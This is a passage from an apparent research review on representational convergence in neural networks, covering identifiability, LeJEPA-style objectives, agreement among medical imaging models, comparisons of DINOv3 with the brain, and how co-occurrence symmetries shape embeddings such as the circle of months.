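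A linear map can undo that rotation but not a twist. A twist might turn each point about the centre by 180 degrees for each unit of distance from it, so that a point at distance 1 makes half a turn and a point at distance 2 makes a full turn. Each ring of the cloud turns as a whole, so the cloud looks the same afterwards, but a straight line through it becomes a spiral. A third program could store the twisted positions and untwist them before drawing.

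This problem, called non-identifiability, also arises with non-Gaussian variables. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) builds on a known result that an invertible transformation can turn any latent variables into independent standard Gaussians. Rotating those Gaussians and transforming them back gives new variables that fit the data equally well. These steps lose no information, so they don't affect Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee, which is only that one latent is a function of another. But the data don't determine the layout of the latent variables, which both CKA and a linear map depend on. Recovering the layout requires a further assumption, part of which has to be built into the learner.

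In Zhang and colleagues' work, the learner's assumption is a preference for simple solutions. Their latent variables are bits, written as +1 or −1, and they measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of bits it multiplies together. With two latent bits *a* and *b*, a network could store *a* and *b*, or *a* and *c*, where *c* = *ab* records whether *a* and *b* match.

| Task | Degree if the network stores *a* and *b* | Degree if it stores *a* and *c* |
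|---|---|---|
| Report *b* | 1 | 2, since *b* = *ac* |
| Report whether *a* and *b* match | 2 | 1 |

If both tasks are equally common, neither representation has an advantage. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when all possible tasks are equally likely, every representation that keeps the information is equally complex on average, so extra tasks, however many, would not determine which one is learned. If tasks that are simple functions of the true bits are even slightly more common, the learner with the lowest total degree recovers those bits, apart from their order and signs.

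Extra tasks can therefore lead a network to learn the world's latent variables, but only when most of the tasks are simple in those variables and the learner measures simplicity in a compatible way. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with an incompatible architecture, for which different functions are simple, can learn other variables. Park's seven tasks fit the theory well because they are all short formulas in the coordinates. But the theorem assumes an unlimited number of tasks and a learner that minimises degree perfectly. It also requires some tasks whose answer is one of the latent variables, and none of Park's tasks has a city's coordinate as its answer.

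### An objective that expects a Gaussian world

Another way to choose among layouts is to build an assumption into the training objective. LeJEPA, a method for learning from unlabelled data, trains a network to give similar representations to related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video. A network could do this trivially by giving every input the same representation, so LeJEPA also pushes the overall distribution of representations towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction.

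Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this is enough when the world is Gaussian too. The latent variables *z* in their world change from one observation to the next according to

*z*′ = ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, controls how similar the two observations are. If the representations form exactly the required Gaussian and are as close within pairs as possible, they must equal the true latent variables up to a rotation or reflection.

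The proof splits each output of the network into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If their shares of the variance are *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, the correlation between the outputs for the two observations is

*w*₁ρ + *w*₂ρ² + *w*₃ρ³ + …

Because ρ is below 1, every nonlinear part lowers the total. With ρ = 0.95, a purely linear output has a correlation of 0.95, while one that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of about 0.94. This is why the twist fails. It keeps the cloud Gaussian but moves some neighbouring points apart.

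Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse: among worlds whose latent variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by additive noise, only the Gaussian world guarantees linear recovery. In simulations, recovery was best when the latent variables were Gaussian and worsened as their distribution became flatter or more heavy-tailed.

The theorem requires an assumption about the world and a matching assumption in the learner. This match can easily fail, as in experiments with a simulated robot arm. When the arm's two joint angles followed the Gaussian process above, R² between the angles and the representation reached 0.95 in both directions. When the angles came from the movements of an arm trained to reach a target, they never explained more than about half of the variation in the representation. The arm and how it was drawn stayed the same, but the change in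 movement broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once.

### Three worlds crossed with three assumptions

Many latent variables aren't Gaussian. An angle, for example, returns to its starting value after a full turn. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to such cases. The paper proves that if the latent variables are spread evenly over a sphere and the objective pushes the representations towards the same sphere, the best representation is again the true one up to a rotation or reflection.

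The guarantee is somewhat stronger than in the Gaussian world. On an ordinary sphere, the first nonlinear parts have a correlation of ρ³ between observations instead of ρ², so the output that was 20% nonlinear would reach about 0.93 instead of 0.94. This advantage shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

They then paired each of three worlds with each of three targets, which are the shapes that the objective pushes the representations towards. In the Gaussian world, a robot moves across a flat picture. In the spherical world, a camera views a model of a rabbit from a random direction. In the toroidal world, an arm has two joints that can each turn a full circle. The two joint angles specify a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one angle giving the position around the ring and the other the position around the tube. All nine combinations used the same image network,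 except that the output size depended on the target.

The table gives the R² of a linear map from the representation back to the latent variables.

| World | Gaussian target (2 outputs) | Spherical target (3 outputs) | Toroidal target (4 outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (2 coordinates) | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Spherical (3 coordinates) | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Toroidal (4 coordinates) | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 (successful runs) |

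The matching target worked best in each world, which is an interaction between world and learner. Switching from the Gaussian to the spherical target lowers recovery by 0.086 in the Gaussian world and raises it by 0.329 in the spherical world. Averaging the two effects gives a gain of 0.12, which obscures the loss in the Gaussian world.

However, the number of outputs explains the large differences more simply than geometry does. A direction in space takes three coordinates, and the Gaussian target allows only two outputs. A network that kept two coordinates perfectly and lost the third would score 2/3, or 0.667, very close to the 0.669 in the table. The toroidal world has four coordinates, so keeping two would give 0.50 and keeping three would give 0.75, close to the actual scores of 0.493 and 0.737. Klindt and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave a network fewer outputs than there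 were latent variables. It kept as many variables as it had outputs and recovered the rest poorly.

The reverse test supports this explanation. In the spherical world, a linear map from the latent variables predicted the Gaussian-target representation almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. The representation was therefore close to a flat projection of the sphere. The sphere determines this projection, but the projection doesn't show whether a point was on the near or the far side. Nicollier and colleagues take the gap between 0.997 and 0.669 as a sign of mismatched geometry. They limited the Gaussian target to two outputs because a two-dimensional surface can't fill a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud. The mismatch therefore led to the shortage of outputs, but the gap reflects that shortage and hardly any distortion.

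The networks in the upper right of the table provide better evidence of distortion, because they had more outputs than they needed and still did worse than the matched ones. Recovery fell to 0.909 in the Gaussian world with the spherical target, and to 0.921 in the spherical world with the toroidal target. The latent variables also predicted these representations less well (R² of about 0.75 and 0.74), so the networks had distorted the latent space to fit the target.

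The toroidal results need more caution. Only five of ten matched runs succeeded, and the matched score of 0.996 is their average. The other five averaged 0.597, and including them would lower the score to about 0.80. The failed runs could be identified without the latent variables, because representations within a pair were further apart than in the successful runs. But Nicollier and colleagues excluded failed runs only for this combination. The score of 0.606 for the Gaussian world with a toroidal target averages three runs that varied widely, and some of those may have failed in the same way.

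In a second experiment, the network has enough outputs. The latent variables are the starting positions of two particles that move on separate spheres and affect each other, and the network sees only a later part of their paths. With six outputs, the matched target gave an R² of 0.83, while a Gaussian target gave 0.68, or 0.75 when the researchers enforced it by a different method. With 130 outputs, the matched target gave 0.97 and the Gaussian ones 0.79 and 0.85. Matching the geometry therefore helps even when the number of outputs is equal. However, this experiment had only one kind of world, so it can't show that the preference reverses in another.

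Nicollier and colleagues measured recovery and did not compare the networks with one another, but their results imply that the shape an objective assumes can affect how closely two copies of the same learner agree about the same world. Two networks that recover the whole sphere differ only by a rotation or reflection, so their linear CKA would be 1. Two networks that each keep only a flat projection may keep different ones, since a sphere has no preferred direction. If the two projections fall on planes at right angles, they share only one coordinate, and their linear CKA is 0.5.

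## How much does the training objective decide when networks learn from images?

In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much the objective affects agreement between copies of the same learner. Developers fit small diagnostic classifiers to the activations of a foundation model, a large network trained once on many images. The researchers were concerned that a classifier may fail when a new model replaces the old one, unless both models represent images alike.

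Public medical models agree very little. On chest X-rays, two of the 18 models compared shared on average less than one of an image's ten nearest neighbours, a fraction of 0.091. Chance agreement was 0.004 with the 2,500 images used, and an untrained network shared 0.036 with the public models. Agreement was highest, at 0.300, on microscope images of tissue. Some of that agreement came from the models' shared origins. UNI and Phikon-v2, two tissue models built with the same published recipe, shared 0.603 of their neighbours on these images.

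Larger public models agreed more with the other models (rank correlation 0.575), but they also have greater width, meaning more activations per image. With width held fixed, the correlation fell to 0.274 and was no longer significant. Size and width are correlated at 0.90, so data from 18 models can hardly separate their effects.

### Five objectives on the same X-rays

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained 101 networks to isolate the causes. The main group used five training objectives on the same 121,135 chest X-rays from one hospital in Boston. Masked image modelling hides 75% of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. Self-distillation shows the network one view of an image and trains it to match the output that a second network, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the first network's, gives for another view. Image-image contrastive learning makes the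 representations of two random crops of one image more alike than those of different images. Image-report contrastive learning does the same with an X-ray and the radiologist's report. Label supervision trains the network to predict which of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs, are present.

In the main group, networks trained on different objectives shared the same architecture, random cropping and number of training steps. Each objective was run with three seeds at each of two network sizes, small and base. Other groups varied the kind of image, the type of label, the starting weights, the patients in the training data or the training recipe, but not in every combination.

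The researchers fixed four decision rules before computing any results. The rule for objectives compares networks that differ only in their seed, and counts the objective as a cause only if average agreement varies more between objectives than between pairs of seeds within any one objective.

| Images and network size | Label supervision | Other objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, small | 0.062 | 0.411–0.653 |
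| Chest, base | 0.068 | 0.419–0.587 |
| Chest, second recipe, small | 0.100 | 0.668 and 0.802 |
| Tissue, small | 0.273 | 0.450–0.603 |
| Tissue, base | 0.360 | 0.371–0.468 |

The results met the rule in the first four rows but not in the last. There, one masked-image network scored only 0.365 and 0.376 for agreement with the other two, which scored 0.664 with each other. The spread among these scores, 0.299, exceeded the spread of 0.108 between the objectives. With only three seeds, one unusual network can determine whether a row meets the rule.

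Small chest networks with different objectives agreed at 0.091 on average, compared with 0.062 for two label-supervised networks. Label supervision also gave low agreement between small and base networks (0.057), compared with 0.354 to 0.497 under the other objectives. Agreement between seeds was similarly low (0.047 to 0.094) for networks trained on labels from a German hospital, whether the labels recorded the presence, severity or side of a finding.

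Poor learning cannot explain this. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to each network's activations and measured how often the classifiers ranked an X-ray with a finding above one without it (chance is 0.5). The small label-supervised networks scored 0.797, second only to those trained with reports (0.825). The image-image networks scored lowest, at 0.734, even though they had the second-highest agreement between seeds. Clinical information does not in itself reduce agreement either, since the networks trained with reports agreed most.

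The effect of the objective also depends on the images. For small networks, convergence was 0.349 lower with label supervision than with the least convergent alternative on chest X-rays, and 0.177 lower on tissue images. For base networks, the gaps were 0.351 and 0.011. This looks like an interaction between world and learner, but the two collections also differed in repetition and labeling. Each tissue image appeared about 600 times during training, compared with about 85 times for each chest X-ray. The tissue labels were nine exclusive classes, while the X-ray labels were 13 findings that can occur together.

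The study has 48 networks, one for each combination of two image types (chest X-rays and tissue images), four objectives, two sizes and three seeds. It compares networks only within each image type, so it does not measure the effect of changing the world they learn from. Running all 48 on a common probe set would allow that measurement without further training.

### Sharing a diagnosis without sharing neighbours

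Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that label supervision controls only the directions that separate the findings and leaves the images' arrangement otherwise free. Contrastive learning has to place every image relative to the others in its batch, and masked modelling has to preserve enough detail to reconstruct each image.

Two networks can have a linear CKA close to 1 and still share few nearest neighbours. Suppose both sort 2,500 images perfectly into the same ten groups of 250, with the groups far apart and in the same arrangement, but each network arranges the images within a group at random. Linear CKA is then close to 1. But an image's ten nearest neighbours all come from the 249 others in its group, so the two networks share on average only 10/249 of them, or about 0.04.

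The published comparison of objectives uses only neighbour overlap and a related local score, so it can't distinguish this case from a deeper disagreement. A test with global scores is still missing, as the paper acknowledges. In a synthetic model with labels of varying informativeness, two label-predicting networks always agreed less than two networks that reconstructed their inputs. This result supports the explanation in principle, but the researchers did not test it in the medical networks.

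Transferring classifiers between networks gives some indirect evidence. If each X-ray is described by its similarity to 1,024 reference X-rays in the same network, a classifier fitted on one network can run on another. Among the controlled chest networks, classifiers transferred to a network that had learned from labels reached about 60% of the above-chance performance of classifiers fitted on that network directly. For networks that had learned from pairs of images, the figure was only 41%. The label-trained networks were therefore among the easiest to transfer a diagnosis to, even though they shared the fewest neighbours with their own copies.

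Among the public models, transferred classifiers kept 98.7% of their original score with a linear map fitted on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays, and performed at chance without one. Another of the four rules allowed the claim that convergence enables transfer only if pairs with higher neighbour overlap also transferred better through the reference X-rays. The correlation was 0.240 and not significant, so the claim was not supported. A later analysis, which no rule covered, found a correlation of 0.625 for transfer through the linear map.

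Comparisons of public tissue models suggest that the objective affects more than neighbour scores. In *MOSAIC*, models trained with the same type of objective were more alike than others in all 42 combinations of similarity measure and image setting. Models from the same architectural family were less alike than others in seven of the 42. Among four models with the same type of objective, the two with identical architectures had a linear CKA about 0.2 lower than the other pairs. But only one model in *MOSAIC* had learned from labels, so the paper can't test whether labels in particular reduce global agreement.

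### The same starting weights, but different patients

Most of the 101 networks started from DINOv3, a public vision model that Meta had trained on 1.7 billion images, rather than from random weights. For these networks, the seed could change only the extra output layers and the random choices during training, such as the order and cropping of the images. Two of them trained with different seeds are therefore less independent than two networks trained from scratch.

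The networks started from DINOv3 but did not stay close enough to it to explain their agreement. On chest X-rays, small networks shared between 0.033 and 0.146 of their neighbours with DINOv3, while most shared far more with another seed of the same objective. The common starting point could still have made them change in similar ways during training. To test this, the researchers trained one small network per objective from random weights and checked whether it was closest to the DINOv3-based networks with the same objective. This was true for both contrastive objectives and masked modelling, but not for self-distillation or label supervision. Across all objectives, the new networks were not significantly closer to those with the same objective. They also had a slightly different architecture and usually performed worse, so the large agreement between seeds may depend partly on DINOv3.

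A smaller experiment crossed the seed with the training patients. The researchers split the Boston patients into two non-overlapping groups and trained two small image-image networks on each. Agreement was 0.780 between networks with the same seed but different patients, 0.594 between networks with the same patients but different seeds, and 0.590 when both differed.

When the seeds differed, changing every patient lowered agreement by only 0.004. Changing the patients had more effect when the seed stayed the same, since repeating a training run exactly would give an agreement of 1. A shared seed probably raises agreement because both networks begin with the same output layers, though the study doesn't test this. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

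Earlier experiments found that agreement between networks rises with the share of training examples they have in common. This result suggests that, for one contrastive objective and tens of thousands of images, the particular examples matter little. Both groups of patients came from the same hospital, so the networks saw different samples of one world, and the result does not show that the world itself matters little.

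### What do the shared neighbours have in common?

Two networks can represent an X-ray similarly because both capture the patient's condition or because both capture how the hospital produced the image. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues averaged each X-ray's neighbour overlap over all 153 pairs of public models to see which images the models represent similarly. They then tested how well various properties of the X-rays predict this average.

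| Property of the X-ray | Variation explained alone | Added to the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 48.3% | 13.8% |
| View (direction of the X-rays through the chest) | 35.9% | 1.7% |
| Sex and age | 15.4% | 1.4% |
| Medical findings | 10.4% | 0.7% |

The source dataset predicts agreement far better than the findings do. Hospitals differ in both their patients and the views they take, so these properties overlap, which makes the second column much smaller than the first.

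The number of images in each dataset may explain part of the dataset's effect. Average agreement ranged from 0.071 on the Boston X-rays to 0.334 on a Vietnamese collection of children's X-rays, which contributed only 38 of the 2,500 images. If every model put the children's X-rays in one group and arranged that group at random, two models would still share 10/37 of the neighbours, or 0.27. Most of the high score could therefore come simply from the models recognising this collection. They might recognise it from the equipment or from a feature of the patients, the size of a child's chest.

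The evidence on scanners is mixed. In another collection, a linear classifier could identify which of 15 manufacturers had made the scanner for 85.7% of the X-rays, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one, so the models represent the equipment. But if the scanner were a major source of agreement, overlap should fall when all the X-rays come from one manufacturer, because the models can no longer sort them by scanner. No pair of models showed a significant drop. The manufacturer is only one part of how a hospital makes an image, so the test doesn't rule out the view, the patient's position or later processing as sources of agreement.

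The models' agreement is less likely to come from familiarity with particular images. Three of the models had trained on some of the Boston X-rays, but agreement was about the same on a collection published after all the models.

The models' neighbours also did not match clinical judgement. A radiologist looked at 300 sets of three X-rays and chose which of two was clinically more similar to the third. The models made the same choice in 43% to 51% of cases, where chance would give 50%. A second radiologist agreed with the first on 73 of 100 sets. Many of the sets had no clear answer, because the X-rays were chosen at random. Even in the 77 sets where only one candidate shared a finding with the third X-ray, no model did significantly better than chance, though 77 sets are too few to reveal a small advantage.

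Magnification also affects how similarly models represent the same tissue. When *MOSAIC* repeated its comparison of five tissue models at three magnifications, average linear CKA fell from 0.609 at 5× to 0.592 at 10× and 0.553 at 20×. The models' representations were more similar for the broad layout of the tissue than for the detail of its cells.

These effects complicate the world contrast, because the world that produces a medical image includes the scanner as well as the body. If two architectures trained on one hospital's X-rays both learned to recognise its equipment, they would agree more with each other than with networks trained on another hospital's X-rays. The contrast would be positive even if the two had learned nothing in common about disease. An experimenter could separate the effects of anatomy and scanner by simulating X-rays in which the two vary independently, or by X-raying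 the same artificial chest on several machines.

The objective may also determine how much the scanner affects what a network learns. Two crops of one X-ray usually carry the same traces of the scanner, so a contrastive network can use these traces to match the crops. A network trained on labels is less likely to keep the traces unless they help predict a finding. This difference could explain why the image-image networks agreed so well but diagnosed so poorly. It would have to be tested in the controlled networks, because the analysis of datasets and views covers only the public ones.

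### Photographs, satellite images and cells

Meta researchers made a much larger change to the images while keeping the objective the same. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of DINOv3 and compared them with recordings of the human brain. Five had between 21 million and 7 billion weights and learned from 1.7 billion ordinary images. An earlier version of the paper, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), lists the sources of these images as public Instagram posts, street views and the ImageNet collection. The other three each had 300 million weights and learned from 10 million images, one from ordinary images, one from satellite pictures and one from fluorescence microscope images of cells.

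The brain data came from people looking at photographs. Eight had functional MRI scans, which show where in the brain activity changes, and four had magnetoencephalography, which tracks activity from moment to moment. Raugel and colleagues fitted a linear map from a network's activations to the brain's responses and tested it on images left out of the fit. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. They also tested whether the order of the network's layers matched the order in which brain areas process an image, in space and in time.

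Of the effects whose sizes were reported, training's was the largest. In the 7-billion-weight network, it raised the average encoding score across brain locations from 0.03 to 0.09. The highest score at any single location was 0.45. The average score got halfway to its final value within about the first 2% of training. Scores for areas near the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first receives signals from the eyes, reached their halfway points sooner than scores for areas at the front of the brain.

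Model size mattered much less. The score rose from 0.096 with 21 million weights to 0.101, 0.105 and then 0.107 with 1.1 billion, a gain of only 0.011 for a network about fifty times larger. The largest network scored 0.09, lower than the smallest, but the paper reports that result in a separate analysis, so the figures may not be comparable.

Ordinary images gave significantly higher scores than satellite or cell images on all three measures. The paper plots these differences but does not state their size. Training on satellite and cell images still made the networks more similar to the brain than they were before training.

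Raugel and colleagues conclude that size, training and image type each have their own effect and also interact. The design supports some of these interactions, such as extra size helping more in frontal areas than in the primary visual cortex. But it can't show an interaction between size and image type, because only the 300-million-weight network learned from more than one type. Crossing the four smaller sizes with the three image types, at 10 million images each, would take 12 networks. Each would need to be trained from several seeds, because the reported tests don't measure how much a newly trained network would differ.

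Changing the image type counts as changing the world here, and it is a much larger change than swapping one collection of web photographs for another. Satellite pictures and images of cells show different things, and instruments record them differently. The comparison also resembles a world contrast with the brain as the second learner. A network trained on ordinary images has learned about the same visual world as the brain, and it agreed with the brain more than a network trained on satellite images, which show a different world.

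However, the probe set favours the same network, because the brain responses were all to photographs and it was the only one of the three trained on them. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that its advantage might come from this familiarity, or from simple statistics of colour and texture, rather than from the objects people encounter. They suggest recording people's responses to other kinds of image. Comparing the three networks with one another would not settle the matter, because they share an architecture and objective. A true world contrast would require a second type of learner trained on the same three collections.

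### One prediction objective, several encoders

If the objective has so much influence, training different networks on the same one might make them converge. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with world models, which predict what will happen in an environment after a given action. In each model, a pretrained, frozen encoder turns each picture into a list of features, and a six-layer transformer, the predictor, learns to predict the features of the next picture.

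The encoders came from four families. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are vision transformers. DINOv2 was originally trained by self-supervised learning, SigLIP to match images with text, and MAE to fill in hidden patches. ResNet18 is a small convolutional network. The researchers trained separate predictors in five simulated environments, with tasks that included finding a way through a maze, pushing a block and moving a rope. They chose the fully trained predictor with the smallest DINOv2 encoder as a reference because it planned most reliably. They then measured how many neighbours the other predictors shared with it.

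The predictors with SigLIP and MAE encoders moved towards the reference in most environments. Those with larger DINOv2 encoders were close to it from the start, and the one with a ResNet encoder stayed far from it throughout. Li and colleagues plot the overlaps but do not list their values. The gap between ResNet and the rest remained when they used a SigLIP or MAE predictor as the reference. The gap also remained after up to 50 passes through the data instead of ten, although agreement did not keep rising.

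The predictors probably did not just copy the partial agreement already present among their frozen encoders. Early in training, they usually agreed with each other less than the encoders did. Agreement then often recovered, but the predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders in the process. The encoders could still have influenced the outcome, because the objective had the same form for every predictor but each learned to predict its own encoder's features.

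Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters to connect them. In the maze, every combination reached the goal in 72% to 90% of attempts. In a harder environment with a wall, combinations of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded in 62% to 64%, compared with 90% and 86% for the original models. Success in that environment fell to 2% or less when MAE supplied the first three layers, but was 42% with DINOv2 first and MAE second, so compatibility depended on the order. The adapters may account for some of the combinations' success, and joining a trained half to an untrained one would show how much.

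The study attributes the difference between ResNet's predictor and the others to the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Poor performance could explain part of it, since the ResNet model succeeded in only 26% of block-pushing attempts, compared with 68% to 90% for the other models. But its predictor also differed in the maze, where the model succeeded in 76% of attempts, slightly more than the three larger DINOv2 models. This makes a difference in representation a more likely explanation than a failure to learn.

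The gap between the standard ResNet18 and the three transformer families may not come from architecture alone. The ResNet18 was trained to classify labelled images, while the transformers were trained without class labels. The ResNet18 is also small, and its features are not in the patch format that the predictor's design assumes. Adding a convolutional encoder trained without labels and a transformer encoder trained with them would complete a two-by-two design and show how much of the gap comes from the architecture and how much from the objective.

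## What happens to agreement when real data are shuffled or altered?

Satellite pictures differ from ordinary photographs in so many ways that comparing networks trained on each can't show which difference matters. Experimenters have finer control when they alter a single real dataset, ideally removing one kind of structure and preserving the rest. They then train every type of learner from scratch on both the original and the altered data.

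If a transformer and a recurrent network agree after training on the original data but not after training on the altered data, their agreement depended on whatever the alteration removed, provided both networks learned the altered data well. If they still agree as much as before, the agreement came from the structure that remains or from something the learners share.

### A ladder of alterations

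The sentence *heavy snow fell in January* is an example from a large collection of text. Each row of the table shows a different way of altering the whole collection.

| Alteration | Possible result | Word frequency | Co-occurrence | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap word identities consistently | quiet lamp sang of Tuesday | Kept, under new names | Kept, under new names | Kept |
| Shuffle words within each sentence | fell January heavy in snow | Kept | Kept within sentences | Lost |
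| Shuffle words across the collection | was January the of blue | Kept exactly | Lost | Lost |
| Sample words independently | the of snow the in | Kept on average | Lost | Lost |

In the consistent swap, every *snow* becomes *lamp*, and every *lamp* becomes some other word. A network that starts with no knowledge of particular words faces the same problem as before, so it should represent *lamp* as it would have represented *snow*. Its agreement with a network trained on the original text will be high if we compare its *lamp* with the other network's *snow*, and low if we compare *snow* with *snow*. The swap is a good test of whether networks agree because of how words are spelled.

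The last two alterations leave almost the same information. If networks still agree after either one, that agreement can come from little more than word frequencies and the networks' own biases. It is therefore a stricter baseline than agreement between untrained networks, which have not learned the frequencies.

Images can be altered in similar ways. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way loses no information. A network that connects every pixel to every neuron in its first layer would learn just as well, but a convolutional network would do worse because its filters rely on neighbouring pixels being related. Cutting each image into patches and scrambling them keeps the textures but loses the overall shapes. Randomising the labels leaves the images unchanged but breaks their link with the labels, so a classifier can only memorise the training labels.

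All of these alterations require retraining the networks. If pictures and captions are shuffled only when scoring two trained networks, neither network changes, and the score gives only the chance level used in calibration.

### Why the months form a circle

Language models tend to arrange the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain this shared representation by the statistics of text. In English Wikipedia, how often two months occur near each other, compared with chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. For example, relative to chance, January appears near February about as often as November appears near December.

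The explanation starts from word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers. Methods such as word2vec learn these lists from words that occur near one another. To a good approximation, they make the dot product of two words' lists (multiply matching numbers and add the results) as close as possible to

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / [½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)]

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities. The result is zero when they occur together as often as chance predicts, and it is close to the pointwise mutual information in Huh and colleagues' idealized world.

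Four seasons with invented values are enough to show where the circle comes from.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, which makes the table a circulant matrix. Multiplying it by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1.4, 0, −1.4, 0), the same pattern 1.4 times as large. Such a pattern is called an eigenvector, and 1.4 is its eigenvalue. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue, while the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 0.2. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) disappears when we subtract the average.

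Each coordinate of an embedding is one of these patterns, scaled to length one and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. This puts winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84), evenly spaced around a circle. The alternating pattern adds a third coordinate of 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle.

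Every circulant matrix has wave patterns like these, and its entries determine only how large each wave is. With twelve months, the waves repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval between months, the wave that repeats *n* times a year has a size roughly proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσ*n*)²), where a larger σ means a slower fall. The yearly wave is therefore the largest, so the representation is mainly a circle.

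Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months in embeddings calculated from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion weights. The sequence of years from 1700 to 2020 has two ends, so it forms an open curve, with kinks at the two world wars. *May* lies off the circle in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma the distortion fades when the prompt makes clear that the word means the month.

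The proof covers word embeddings, and its success with Gemma has been observed but not proved. The argument also assumes that the learner compresses co-occurrences by keeping the largest patterns. A learner trained on the same text that weighted the patterns differently could represent the circle less prominently.

### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues then removed all the information about which months occur together. They set all 144 month-to-month entries in a table of co-occurrences to their chance values, out of 625 million entries for 25,000 words. They trained no language model on altered text, although their abstract gives the example of deleting every sentence in which two months co-occur. With 1,000 numbers per word, the recalculated embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the co-occurrences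 that the edit had removed.

This edit is in one way cleaner than deleting sentences, which would also have removed some co-occurrences between months and other words. Those other words explain why the circle survives. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year, *t*, as a latent variable that affects many words at once:

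*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) [1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)]

Here *t*ᵢ is the time of year when word *i* is most common, and *g* is largest at zero and falls off on either side. If words occur independently once we know the time of year, averaging over the year gives

*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) [1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)]

where *K* depends only on the interval between the two words' peak times. The whole seasonal vocabulary therefore has a nearly circulant table, not just the months. The eigenvalues of its waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit affects only twelve of them. In a large vocabulary, the edit barely changes the main patterns.

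To test this, Karkada and colleagues calculated embeddings from a much smaller table with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. The months again formed a circle, even with their co-occurrences with one another removed. When the number words from *one* to *seventeen* replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. The error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of seasonal words, and randomly chosen words reduced it less. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by how closely their embeddings followed the calendar, so the test shows only that a few well-chosen words are enough.

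The time of year comes close to Wentworth and Lorell's definition of a natural latent. The model assumes mediation, meaning that words are independent given the time of year. The edit tests a form of redundancy, since the other words still reveal the order of the months after the months' own co-occurrences are removed. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different learners will find this kind of structure.

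The experiment doesn't compare learners on the altered data, so it doesn't test whether they agree there. The ladder would test this. Shuffling words within sentences keeps most of the relevant co-occurrences, so the circle should survive in both a transformer and a recurrent network. Shuffling words across the whole collection should destroy it in both.

### Is the structure of text the structure of the world?

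Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. A symmetry is a way of exchanging words that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, such as moving every month forward by the same number of places. Storan and colleagues proved that the full set of a table's symmetries determines which patterns can appear in the embeddings. For the months, the patterns are waves around a circle, and for points on a sphere they are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on its surface.

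One test of the theory used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The table should stay the same if every chord moves up by the same interval, or if an inversion exchanges major chords with minor ones. A table with exactly these symmetries accounted for 82% of the variation in the real table (R² = 0.822). The theory then predicted the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords in music theory. The cosine similarity between each chord's predicted and actual positions averaged 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

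ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, arranged the chords in much the same way (0.91). But that prediction used ChordBERT's own activations, not chord counts, so the result shows that the activations have the expected symmetry but not that Bach's statistics produced it.

Earlier work had found that large language models represent 188 stars and constellations roughly as points on a sphere. To see whether this arrangement could come from text, Storan and colleagues measured how well co-occurrences in 24 astronomy books matched the angles between objects in the sky. Four observing guides, totaling 131,000 words and word pieces, passed their test, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.45. A Wikipedia sample about 130 times larger had a correlation of 0.01, because it mostly used these names for other things.

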